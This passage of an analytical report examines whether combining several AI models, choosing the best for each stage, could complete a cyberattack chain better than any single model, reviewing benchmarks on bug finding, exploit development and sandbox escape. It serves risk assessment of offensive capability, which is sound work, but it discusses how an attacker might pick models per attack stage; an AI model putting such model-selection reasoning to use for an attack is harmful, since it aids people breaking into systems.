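In the second test, Zhu held out each of those four benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear, and predictions for the other eight benchmarks improved by a similar amount. The single average did better than the three factors with prediction methods based on decision trees, though these methods were less accurate. There seems to be some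 structure beyond general ability, but it is faint and the evidence for it depends on the method.

Studies also differ in how many factors they find. Zhu cites one that found three among 29 models and another that found eight among 60, and points out that the number depends on the rule for keeping factors as well as on the data.

Including models with different release dates makes the general factor look stronger than it is among models available at the same time. Epoch AI explains that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so mixing old and new models raises the correlations. When Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error includes no drop.

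Noise makes models look more different than they are. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) warns that leaderboard scores are very noisy, so it is unclear when a difference in rank reflects a real difference in capability.

### Do models make the same errors?

These correlations between total scores can't show whether two models fail on the same questions. Suppose two models each answer 70% of a test correctly. If they miss the same questions, at least one of them is right on 70% of the test. If their errors are independent, the figure is 91%, and if they never miss the same question, it is 100%. A strong general factor is compatible with all three cases.

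Two models will probably share some errors simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of the test is easy, and each model gets 95% of that half right but only 45% of the hard half. Each model still averages 70%. Even if their errors are independent within each half, at least one model is right on only 85% of the whole test, compared with 91% if all the questions were equally hard. Researchers therefore have to allow for difficulty before concluding that two models share blind spots.

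The low overlap between two leading models on *KWBench* suggests that their errors can differ a lot, but it may partly reflect noise. One benchmark of office work is also weak evidence about cyberattacks or biology. To find out whether a second model could complete a stage that the first one failed, testers would need to publish results for each task, with several attempts by each model.

### Where one model is alone at the top

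Average rankings can hide models that are the best at some tasks. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of 27 models and 51 datasets. The models make predictions from tables of data and are not language models. The paper counts the datasets on which one model is "irreplaceable", meaning that it has the lowest average error and its lead over every other model is statistically significant.

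Nine of the 27 models, including some with mediocre averages, were irreplaceable on at least one dataset. CatBoost, for example, failed on many datasets but was unmatched on others. RealMLP ranked first when the benchmark was published, mainly because it avoided bad results. It was never irreplaceable and reached the top group on only two datasets. Tschalzev and colleagues calculated that a hypothetical model that came sixth on every dataset could rank first on two common measures.

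The share of irreplaceable models may well be lower among language models, because the leading ones have similar designs and learn from much of the same text. Programs for tabular data vary more, since some use decision trees and others use neural networks. The significance test may miss small leads, and it may overstate others because the repeated tests reuse the same data.

The method would suit threat chains well. An analyst could count the stages at which another model is significantly better than the best overall model. If a composite gained only from leads too small to be significant, it would be poor evidence that a set of models had crossed a threshold.

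### How much room is left for a composite?

If one factor explains three-quarters of the variation in scores, that figure covers all the models in a dataset, including weak ones. A composite draws on the leaders, so it may have more to exploit than the figure suggests. In the data of Ho and colleagues, Claude 2.0 and GPT-5 are 1.25 units apart, while the ten best models are within about 0.2 units of each other.

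General ability could explain much less of the difference among leading models than among all models, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose it accounts for 77% of the variation on a benchmark across the whole group, as in Zhu's prediction test, and everything else for 23%. Suppose also that the leading models' spread in general ability is a fifth of the whole group's. Variation depends on the square of the spread, so the general part shrinks from 77 to about 3, while the rest stays at 23. General ability would then explain only about 12% of the differences among the leaders.

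The other 88% is an upper limit on what a composite could use, because it includes noise and the effects of setups and refusals. The differences may also be smaller among top models, especially on benchmarks they have nearly solved.

Even so, when models are close in overall ability, which one scores higher can easily vary by benchmark. The typical error when Zhu predicted a score from the average of the others was 0.47 standard deviations. If such errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a model expected to trail another by one standard deviation would still beat it on about 7% of benchmarks, and a model expected to trail by 0.2 would win on about 38%.

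The leading models of November 2026 fit this pattern. Mowshowitz reports that Epoch's index of overall capability rated Astra and Fable 5.2 equal. But Astra was substantially ahead on GDPx, with its gains concentrated in science-heavy fields.

Ho and colleagues' scale also lets us express these differences in months. Models improve by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, so the 0.2 units between the best model and the tenth-best amount to about four months of progress. The tenth-best model would lead at a stage only if its special strength there were worth more than four months of general progress. That would be a large advantage for a general-purpose model, but it seems possible where a developer has invested heavily in one kind of work.

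### Are profiles converging?

The leading models have become closer in overall ability. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped its index for about a year after its release in March 2023, while the next-longest lead lasted just over three months. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with uncertainty ranges more than ten points wide. Similar overall scores don't show that models have the same strengths and weaknesses, and tests that are nearly solved can hide differences. For example, ten models in ARC Prize's list share a score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

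Whether profiles will converge depends on why the general factor exists. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which a single underlying ability drives performance on all tasks, so anything that raises it helps everywhere. The alternative is a "contingent" world, in which abilities are separate and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's success in agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world, though Epoch notes that they might spend the money even if skills transferred well between tasks.

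If the contingent explanation is right, developers would tend to converge on skills that many customers want, such as coding, but would have less reason to converge on the specialised skills that some stages of a threat chain require. Large differences between models could therefore persist in those specialised skills even as commercial benchmark scores became similar.

Evidence on how models' profiles have changed over time is scarce. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracks the general factor across 14 benchmarks and 39 models from 2019 to 2025. As its title suggests, the factor did not strengthen steadily. If it has weakened, model rankings now vary more from one benchmark to another, although a change in the mix of benchmarks could have the same effect. There is therefore a good case that models are converging in overall ability, but it is unproven that their profiles are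 converging too.

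## How large is the gain from choosing the best model for each task, once luck is removed?

Selection bias can make a set of models look much stronger than its best member even when all the models are identical. Two studies from 2026 suggest that sending each type of task to the model best at it raises the share of tasks solved by about five to seven percentage points. Reports of much larger gains usually depend on choosing the model after seeing the results, or on giving the set many more attempts than the single model.

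### Two identical models

Suppose two copies of the same model each have a 50% chance of success at every task. If each copy tries a task once, at least one succeeds 75% of the time. Oracle selection, which credits every task to whichever copy passed it, would therefore give the pair a score of 75%. But a user who picked either copy beforehand would succeed half the time, so the other 25 points are selection bias.

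The error compounds across a chain of stages. With three stages, the naive composite is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%, while the true figure is 12.5%.

Repeated runs reduce the bias slowly. If each copy makes ten attempts at a task and the analyst takes the higher of the two success rates, that rate still averages 59%, which gives a 20% success rate over three stages. Adding models increases the bias. The best of 21 identical models, with ten attempts each, would appear to succeed 79% of the time.

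The bias is much smaller if the analyst picks one model for a whole stage by its average over many tasks. With 100 test tasks per stage, the better of two identical models would score about 53% on average, which would give 15% over the chain.

One run of each model can't show whether an apparent gain is real. The table gives three cases in which two models both average 50%.

| | At least one succeeds, one try each | Better model for each task, chosen beforehand with perfect knowledge | Two tries by one model |
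|---|---|---|---|
| Every task is a coin flip for both models | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Each model always solves half the tasks, and the two halves are unrelated | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Both models always solve the same half | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first two cases look the same after one run of each model, but only in the second do the models have different strengths.

### Choosing before and after the answer

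Someone can actually reach the 75% success rate in the first case by running both copies, if they can reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one. But running one copy twice would work just as well, so the gain comes from the extra attempt and the checking.

Choosing a model in advance requires knowing which one suits the task, whereas choosing among finished answers requires a reliable way to check them, which is easier to find for code than for a plan.

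*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) separates three quantities. The largest is the oracle gain, which comes from choosing a model after seeing which answers are right. The second is the most that anyone could gain using only information available before the models answer, such as the wording of the question. The last is the gain that a particular selection method achieves on new questions, which can be negative.

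They also prove that the usual estimate of the first quantity is slightly low on average, because the best single model's score is itself the highest of several scores and so is inflated by luck. People overestimate the gain when they treat the oracle's gain as something they could get by choosing models beforehand.

Even an oracle with a perfect checker can be misleading, because some tests reward guessing. If 21 models guessed at random on a multiple-choice question with four options, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time, but a checker would need to have the answer already to pick out the right guess.

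### The Capability Frontier

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious attempt to remove luck. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks covering coding, reasoning, medicine, factual accuracy, instruction following and agent tasks. The models date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All eleven authors list an affiliation with Martian, a company that sells model routing, so they have a commercial interest in large gains from choosing between models.

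For *L* equally good models with *G* runs each, and noise that follows a bell curve, they derive an approximate formula for the bias:

bias ≈ *σ* √(2 ln *L* / *G*)

Here *σ* is the spread of a model's results from one run to the next. Quadrupling the number of runs halves the bias, while doubling the number of models from 21 to 42 raises it by 11%. The formula overestimates the bias for pools of this size. For 21 models that each have a 50% chance of success on every run, with ten runs each, it gives 39 points, but the exact figure is 29.

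Fowler and colleagues correct for the bias in two ways. The first is to fit a curve to the oracle's score, which falls as the number of runs rises, and extrapolate to unlimited runs. Their simulations suggest that the simplest version of this curve needs about 50 runs per model. They had ten, so they used a more flexible curve with five parameters, which is a lot to estimate from ten runs.

The second correction is a statistical model in which each question has a topic and a difficulty, and each AI model has an aptitude for each topic. It estimates each AI model's chance of answering each question correctly, and the oracle then picks the model with the highest estimated chance instead of the highest observed score. The main results come from extrapolation, and the statistical model serves as a check.

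Correcting for luck lowered the oracle's average score only slightly, from 89.4% to 88.8%, although it lowered the score on one coding benchmark by 4.5 points. There were few questions that a model was about as likely to get right as wrong. On an average question, a model's more common result, right or wrong, came up in about 92% of its runs.

| Method | Average score | Average cut in error rate | Cut in the average error |
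|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one run | 82.4% | – | – |
| Best model for each question, chosen beforehand with perfect knowledge | 88.8% | 54% | 36% |
| One run of all 21 models, perfect checker | 91.7% | 66% | 53% |
| Ten runs of all 21 models, perfect checker | 95.2% | 82% | 73% |

The headline figures of 54% and 82% are averages of the percentage cuts in errors on the 16 benchmarks, so a nearly solved benchmark counts as much as a hard one. On a test of C++ programming, the score rose from 95.1% to 99.3%, an 86% cut in errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work through a computer's command line, it rose from 40.8% to 49.0%, a cut of only 14%. The last column of the table shows the cuts in the average error across benchmarks, which are 36% and 73%.

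The 82% figure is weak evidence for a composite. It compares one answer from the best model with up to 210 answers from the whole set, so it mixes the benefit of having many models with the benefit of having many attempts. It also assumes a checker that is free and never wrong. Even excluding the checker, the average cost per question rises from $0.17 to $9.34.

The 54% figure is better evidence that models have different strengths, since it doesn't give the set extra attempts. But it still assumes perfect knowledge of each model's chance of answering each question correctly. In the agent tasks, one model carried out each run from start to finish, so the experiment didn't test whether switching models partway through would help. Fowler and colleagues point out that switching at each step could bring larger gains. Handoffs between models could also hurt performance.

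### How much of the gap survives a rerun?

A few studies have measured the effect of luck directly. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) tested the case of identical models by training five versions of one model that reads text and images, changing only the random seed. Each version answered each of 240 geometry problems 16 times, and a problem counted as covered if the version got it right at least twice.

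Choosing the best version for each problem seemed to cover 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single version. To see how much of this gain luck could explain, the researchers pooled all 80 results for each problem and dealt them at random into five made-up versions, which showed an average gap of 9.6 points. When the researchers chose versions using half of the runs and scored them on the other half, the gap was 2.0 points. Small real differences may remain, since in simulations the tests detected a true gap of about five points only half the time.

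Models from different developers should differ more than five versions of one model do, and most of the apparent gain from choosing among them remains after correcting for luck. In the data of Fowler and colleagues, the corrected gain is about nine-tenths of the uncorrected one. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with nine language models in *The Routing Plateau*. When they replaced each model's single result on a question with the majority of ten results, about 93% of the gap between the oracle and the best practical method remained.

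*VidRouteBench* (2026) reports an intermediate case for systems that generate video. Choosing the best option on one run and scoring it on another kept 47% of the apparent gain. The options included the same systems at cheaper and more expensive settings, and some prompts lose less quality than others at a cheap setting. The same analysis of twelve closed models on the RewardBench benchmark found almost no specialisation that could be predicted from the prompt.

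Rerunning the same questions removes only one kind of luck, because a model may reliably solve the questions in a test without being better than other models at similar questions. To find out whether its advantage carries over, testers have to choose models on one set of questions and score them on another.

### Can anyone tell beforehand which model will succeed?

A model router is a program that uses the content of a question to choose which model should answer it. Companies use routers mainly to save money, by sending easy questions to cheap models. A router's performance also shows how much of the oracle's gain is available to someone who has to choose a model before seeing the answers.

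Hu, Bieker and colleagues (2024) built *RouterBench*, an early standard test for routers, from more than 405,000 recorded model results. Later studies have been discouraging. *The Routing Plateau* compares 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and the best result on each was still 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below the oracle. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. One of the best methods was also one of the simplest. It looks up similar questions and picks the model that did well on them.

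The researchers gave eight routers about ten times as much data, larger text encoders and further tuning, but accuracy rose by only 1.24 points on average. They argue that routers mostly learn which models are good overall, and so fail on questions that only a usually weaker model would have answered correctly. On their own benchmark, questions that no more than three of the nine models got right made up 14% of the total but 65% of the gap.

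*LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models and 21 datasets, similarly found that most routing methods performed about equally well, and that several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. Shihab and colleagues tested eight small open models on four benchmarks and found oracle gains of 9.7 to 30.7 points. The best router recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of the gain, depending on the benchmark. In a stricter test that allowed for the number of methods compared, they could not establish that the best of eleven policies beat the best single model.

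A better method might still select well by finding a signal that the tested routers missed. But routers have had thousands of labelled examples to learn from, far more than a misuser would have when choosing between models for an unfamiliar task. People with access to several models also often fail to pick the best one.

The problem may be worst for tasks that models can barely do. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) studies routing for agents that use websites, where the router chooses how to represent a page instead of which model to use. The agents succeeded at 2% to 36% of the tasks, so useful training examples were scarce. The cases a router most needs to learn from also often change from success to failure when the same agent runs again. The paper predicts that routing will become easier to learn as agents improve.

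### One model for each type of task

Choosing one model for a whole type of task is much easier than choosing one for each question. To test how well this simpler method can work, Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 14 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same 294 questions. The questions covered seven types of task, such as coding, school mathematics and extracting data from documents, in English, Korean and Hindi. Every model answered each question twice and got credit only if both answers were right.

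| Method of choosing | Questions answered correctly, out of 294 |
|---|---|
| Best single model (Claude Opus 5) | 245 |
| One model for each language | 248 |
| One model for each type of task | 266 |
| One model for each type and language | 268 |
| Lee's final table, which gives up some accuracy to save money | 262 |
| Oracle | 274 |

The oracle beats the best single model by 29 questions. Choosing by type of task recovers 21 of them, and also considering language recovers two more. Of the eight questions missed when choosing by type alone, seven are coding questions. Using the final table, the models answer 262 questions for $3.33, compared with 245 for $7.69 with Claude Opus 5 alone.

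The gain would probably be smaller on new questions. Lee chose the models and scored them on the same 294 questions, so the results include some luck, possibly a lot. Suppose all 14 models were equally good, each with an 83% chance of answering any question correctly, and their errors were independent. Picking the top scorer on each group of 42 questions would still appear to beat the top scorer overall by about 16 questions. Real models share many of their errors, and all 14 missed the same 20 questions, so luck probably accounts for less than this. Measuring how much less would require a separate set of questions.

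Results also varied between the two runs. Under identical settings, 5.37% of the 4,116 model-question pairs changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Counting only questions that a model answered correctly in both runs removes some of this noise, but a model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly will still pass both runs a quarter of the time. The best single model also depended on the scoring method, with five different models ranking first, alone or tied, across ten methods.

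Finally, each type of task came from a single source, so a model that led on the coding questions might have been better at coding in general or only at that set of questions.

According to figures from Shihab and colleagues, the best single model in *LLMRouterBench* averaged 68.0%, choosing the best model for each dataset gave 73.1%, and the oracle reached 91.6%. The gain of 5.1 percentage points from choosing by dataset is similar to the 7.1 points in Lee's study, but it is only about 22% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle, compared with 72% in Lee's. These shares differ mainly because the oracle in *LLMRouterBench* is much further above the other results, and that distance is the part of the gain that is hardest to use.

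*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) also found only a modest gain from choosing by task. It compared seven open models on four benchmarks with three prompt styles, and measured the gain against the best fixed combination of model and prompt.

### Why task types matter for threat chains

The stages of a threat chain are more like Lee's types of task than like individual questions. An attacker knows beforehand that one stage is mostly programming and another mostly planning, and could use published averages to choose a model for each, without a checker or a prediction for each question. This also limits the number of handoffs, because the attacker changes models only between stages.

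Chains may benefit more than ordinary workloads because their stages are varied. In simulations by Fowler and colleagues with ten models and 30 topics, the oracle gained least when almost all questions were on one topic and most when they were spread evenly across topics.

A modest gain at each stage also compounds over a chain of stages. Claude Opus 5 answered 83.3% of Lee's questions, and choosing the best model for each type of task raised that to 90.5%. If a chain had seven stages with these success rates, the chance of completing all seven would rise from 28% to 50%. If a third of the improvement were luck, it would rise only to 41%. These are not estimates for any real attack, since most of the questions were far easier than the stages of a real attack.

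However, gains at stages where every model was already good would not ease the bottleneck. An analyst therefore needs to measure the gain at each stage, with enough test tasks in each to rule out luck.

### More models or more attempts?

Repeated sampling, or running one model several times on the same task, is the main rival explanation for gains that studies attribute to combining models. Dan (2026), in *FindStatBench*, compared repeated sampling with combining models on 2,329 tasks in which a model writes a program from a mathematical description and hidden test cases check the program.

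The best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 49.3% of the tasks. Eleven models together solved 60.5%, counting a task as solved if at least one of them solved it, a gain of 11.25 percentage points. The first four models accounted for all but about one point of that gain.

Dan also ran a mid-tier model, Qwen3-235B, five times on 497 of the tasks. It solved 37.0% in an average run and 46.9% in at least one of the five, a gain of 9.9 points. Five attempts by one model added nearly as much as ten extra models. Most of the gain came from tasks the model solved in only one or two runs, since it solved just 37.4% in three or more.

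Only the gains from the two methods are similar, although the paper describes both as reaching the same ceiling. Qwen3-235B scored lower with five attempts than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with one, although the figures come from different sets of tasks. A weaker model also has more room to improve, so Qwen's gain doesn't show how much Sonnet would gain from five attempts.

The leading models seem to have different strengths. Sonnet and an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each solved about 49% of the tasks, but each also solved tasks that the other failed (144 for Sonnet and 143 for gpt-oss-120b). Together they solved 55.4%. We would need to compare that six-point gain with the gain from a second attempt by Sonnet to know how much of it comes from having a second model.

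The mathematics of this comparison is simple. Let *f* be the chance that the first model fails a given task and *g* the chance that the second model does. If attempts at the same task are independent, two attempts by the first model both fail with an average probability of E[*f*²], where E means the average over all tasks. One attempt by each model fails with an average probability of E[*fg*]. If the two models are equally good on average, then:

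gain from using a second model for the second attempt = Var(*f*) − Cov(*f*, *g*)

Var(*f*) measures how much the first model's chance of failure varies between tasks, and Cov(*f*, *g*) measures how much of that variation the second model shares. If both models have a 50% chance of solving every task, both terms are zero and trying the second model helps no more than giving the first another attempt. If each model always solves half of the tasks and always fails the rest, and the two halves are unrelated, the gain is 25 percentage points.

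If the first model fails 20% of the time and the second fails 30%, the second model's lower average success rate puts it at a disadvantage of two percentage points on the second attempt. The first model is then the better choice for that attempt unless Var(*f*) exceeds Cov(*f*, *g*) by more than 0.02.

The comparison also has to let models produce enough tokens, or word fragments, to solve the problems. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open models under different token limits. On school mathematics problems, the oracle's lead over the best single model peaked at 16.9 percentage points with a limit of 256 tokens and fell to 3.5 points with a limit of 4,096. The models looked complementary under the tight limit, but several of them could solve the same problems when allowed more tokens.

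The lead did not shrink everywhere. On graduate-level science questions, it was 27.8 points even at the highest token limit, although one of the four models still ran out of tokens on 60% of them. A router that accounted for the token limit captured 14.1% of the oracle's gain on those questions, averaged over all the limits.

A fair test of a composite would use one set of tasks to choose the model for each stage and another to score the result. It would also give the best single model the same number of attempts, the same checker and a similar budget.

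A second model helps most at a stage where the first almost never succeeds. If the first model has a 1% chance at every task in a stage, ten attempts raise its chance to only about 10%, while a model with a 50% chance would do far better in one attempt. But there may be no such model. In two categories of *FindStatBench*, set partitions and binary trees, the five models that Dan compares in detail all scored below 5%, so choosing between them could help little with tasks of that kind.

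## Do different models lead at different stages of a cyberattack?

In the public tests of 2026, one model usually leads at every stage of a cyberattack that testers have measured, though the size of its lead varies. In those cases, a composite of several models would do no better than the leading model alone. The ranking of small models does change from one security task to another, but the evidence comes from very few tasks and omits a stage that is especially hard for models.

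An attacker who relies on a software bug has to find the bug, develop an exploit (a working way to take advantage of it), spread from the first computer to others, and avoid detection. Most tests cover only one or two of these stages.

### Small models and the Mythos bugs

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it described several serious bugs the model had found and gave access only to selected organisations. Within two days, Stanislav Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much smaller models could do a lot of the same analysis. Fort founded AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix bugs.

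Fort gave each model a piece of code containing one of the bugs and asked for an assessment. All eight models spotted a bug in the FreeBSD operating system. A bug in another system, OpenBSD, was subtler and had survived for 27 years, and only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b analysed it fully.

A third test used code that looked dangerous but was harmless. GPT-OSS-120b wrongly flagged it as dangerous, but the smaller GPT-OSS-20b did not. Fort ran this test on more than 25 models, and several large commercial ones failed, including Claude Sonnet 4.5.

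The table shows the six models in Fort's summary. Fort added the test in the last column after a reader found that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a bug in the repaired FreeBSD code.

| Model | Avoided the false alarm | Spotted the FreeBSD bug | Grade on the OpenBSD bug | Recognised the repaired FreeBSD code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | No | Yes | A+ | 3 of 3 runs |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | Yes | C | 0 of 3 |
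| Kimi K2 | Yes | Yes | A− | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | Yes | B− | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes, in 3 of 4 runs | Yes | F | 2 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | No | Yes | B+ | 0 of 1 |

If we exclude the last column, a composite passes the other three tests by using GPT-OSS-120b for the OpenBSD bug and, for instance, GPT-OSS-20b for the false alarm. Whether that beats every single model depends on how we count Kimi K2's A− on the OpenBSD bug. Kimi K2 explained only part of the bug, but Fort counted the grade as a pass. By that standard, Kimi K2 passes all three tests alone and the composite adds nothing. If only a full explanation counts, no single model passes all three, and the composite is ahead.

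With the repaired code included, the composite still passes all four tests, but no single model does, however one grades Kimi K2. This result is weaker than it looks, because the false-alarm test and the repaired-code test both measure whether a model can recognise safe code, yet they give almost opposite results. GPT-OSS-120b failed on the false alarm and was perfect on the repaired code, while GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 did the reverse. Someone who used only one of these tests to choose a model for this stage could easily have picked one that failed the other.

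Fort concludes that there is no stable best model for cybersecurity. The table shows that rankings change from one example to another, but Fort would have needed many examples of each stage to show that they change from one stage to another. Having more examples would also have reduced selection bias.

### Finding where to look

Fort acknowledges the main limits of these tests. The models received the relevant code directly, often with a hint about what to consider, so the results are an upper limit on what they would find searching unaided. They had no tools and could not run code. Fort asked some of them how an attacker might use the FreeBSD bug, but did not test whether any could build a working exploit. AISLE also has a commercial interest in Fort's conclusion that the system around a model matters more than the model.

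*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, a seller of code-scanning software, describes a replication without the hints. Semgrep tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, giving each model eight tries at each bug. When Semgrep supplied the whole file containing the bug, none of the 80 runs produced a fully correct finding.

The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the function (a short, self-contained block of code) containing the bug. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini all identified the FreeBSD bug in every run. Opus 4.6 explained the OpenBSD bug fully in one run and partly in the other seven, but Gemini missed it every time. The models therefore mostly failed at finding the bug in a long file, and were much better at recognising it when shown the right lines.

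Semgrep also argues that using a variety of models helps, because Opus 4.6 and Qwen succeeded on different bugs. In the whole-file test, Qwen mentioned the right function in all eight OpenBSD runs but only one of the eight FreeBSD runs, while Opus 4.6 mentioned it in no OpenBSD runs and seven FreeBSD runs. Choosing the better model for each bug gives 15 successes in 16 runs, compared with nine for Qwen alone.

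However, most of these mentions were secondary to a different, wrong finding. If only the main finding counts, Qwen succeeded once on OpenBSD and GPT-5.4 succeeded twice on FreeBSD. The best combination then has three successes in 16 runs, and GPT-5.4 alone has two. Both calculations also assume oracle selection, which means choosing the best model for each bug in advance. Someone searching for an unknown bug couldn't know which model that was.

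Fort had responded to the complaint about hand-picked code before Semgrep published. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that goes through every file in a large program. A cheap model writes a briefing on each file, looks for bugs, and then reviews its own findings over several rounds. Fort ran the scanner with six models on the whole file containing the FreeBSD bug. GPT-OSS-120b and GPT-5.4 found the bug in all three runs, three other models found it in two, and Qwen3 32B found it in one.

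The scanner also changed which models looked weak. In the earlier test, GPT-OSS-20b reported a bug in the repaired code in every run, but with the scanner it reported none in three runs. The scanner fixed this weakness by having the same model do extra rounds of checking, without adding GPT-OSS-120b as a composite would have.

AISLE then scanned about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core code with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, and got hundreds of possible bugs. AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants and found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. This is good evidence that cheap models can help with an unguided search. But Fort doesn't report finding the OpenBSD bug this way. The scanner also reliably detected only a handful of 15 bugs AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

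The dispute shows how a composite can leave out the hardest stage. Fort's first tests began after somebody had found the right code, so a composite built from them doesn't measure the search. If we add a stage that requires finding the OpenBSD bug in its file and fully explaining it, the composite falls to zero, as does each single model, because no model passed that stage in Semgrep's test. Eight runs are too few to prove that a model can't do it, since a model that succeeded 30% of the time would fail all eight about 6% of the time. Even Semgrep's test leaves out part of the search, because a real attacker also has to choose the file.

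### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Small models matter because anyone can download many of them, but the composite frontier depends mainly on the strongest models. In spring 2026, these were Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some people considered them about equal at hacking, while others saw a large gap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives two reasons for the disagreement.

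Testers used two versions of Mythos Preview. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5, and the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also both scored near the maximum on several older tests, which hid the difference between them.

Results on UK AISI's range, the simulated 32-step network attack, illustrate the first reason. The stronger version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 finished three of ten. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. On a second range, "Cooling Tower", Mythos Preview finished three of ten runs and no other model finished any.

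Both ranges begin with the attacker already inside the network, and neither has active defenders. They mostly test planning and spreading through a network, so they can't show which model is best at breaking in or avoiding detection.

### A closer look at exploit development

The gap is much wider on *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which focuses on developing exploits. It tested nine models on 41 bugs in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Every bug was already public, and the models received a description and the official fix, so the test doesn't cover finding bugs. Each model had three runs per bug, with up to 300 turns per run.

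Lee and Brumley measure how far a model gets towards a full exploit. For four of the models, the table shows the number of bugs on which each model reached each level in at least one run. The sandbox limits the damage a bug in V8 can do.

| Level reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggered the bug | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
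| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Gained some control outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Full code execution | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview is first or tied for first at every level, so choosing the best model for each level means choosing Mythos Preview. Another model might exploit a bug that Mythos Preview couldn't, but the paper has no example. GPT-5.5 achieved full code execution once, when it ran in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, on a bug that Mythos Preview had exploited in all three runs.

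Giving Mythos Preview more attempts helped more than adding GPT-5.5. Lee and Brumley repeated the experiment with "coaching", reminders to submit partial work and to keep going, and Mythos Preview fully exploited 16 bugs. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) counts 21 different bugs across both sets of runs, three more than in the runs without coaching. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues work at Anthropic, whose staff ran all the Claude models, though Lee and Brumley verified the results.

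An attacker without access to Mythos Preview would have had to use the eight models on general release, and among these the lead does change. GPT-5.5 triggered the most bugs, 27 of 41, while Gemini 3.1 Pro most often went on to gain control inside the sandbox, doing so on 16 of the 23 bugs it triggered. Multiplying these two rates, as in the chain formula, gives about 19 of the 41 bugs for the composite, compared with 16 for Gemini alone.

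This small gain has two problems. First, the 23 bugs that Gemini triggered may have been easier than the 27 that GPT-5.5 triggered, in which case Gemini's rate would be lower on GPT-5.5's bugs. Second, Gemini's lead depends on the setup. With coaching, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 bugs, while Gemini fell to eight, partly because technical failures ended many of its runs early. If each model gets the setup that suits it best, GPT-5.5 leads Gemini by 22 to 16.

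The composite also gains little at the harder levels. Escaping the sandbox was a shared bottleneck for the public models. In the standard setup, only GPT-5.5 managed it, on two bugs. No public model reached full code execution in that setup, so their composite also scores zero at the top level.

### Does the gap change from stage to stage?

The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is much smaller on *ExploitGym*, another test of exploit development. The test covers 898 bugs in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux operating system. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them and GPT-5.5 exploited 120.

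This may be partly because the standard version of *ExploitGym* switches off security protections, including V8's sandbox, where Mythos Preview's advantage on *ExploitBench* was greatest. *ExploitGym* also limits each model to two hours, which favours fast models, while *ExploitBench* limits the number of turns. Mythos Preview still leads on both.

It is less clear which model led at finding bugs. Epoch AI notes that 21 major organisations reported far more serious bugs after Anthropic's partners began using Mythos Preview. In May 2026 the number was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, so they may have found more bugs just because they searched more. Mythos Preview found only one minor bug in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* says that AISLE has found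 more than 200 publicly tracked bugs using widely available models. That total also depends on AISLE's system and staff, so it doesn't show which model is best at finding bugs.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly ahead at developing exploits, but that its advantage at finding bugs may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which bugs are serious. Combining models would have helped find bugs only if another model was better at finding them.

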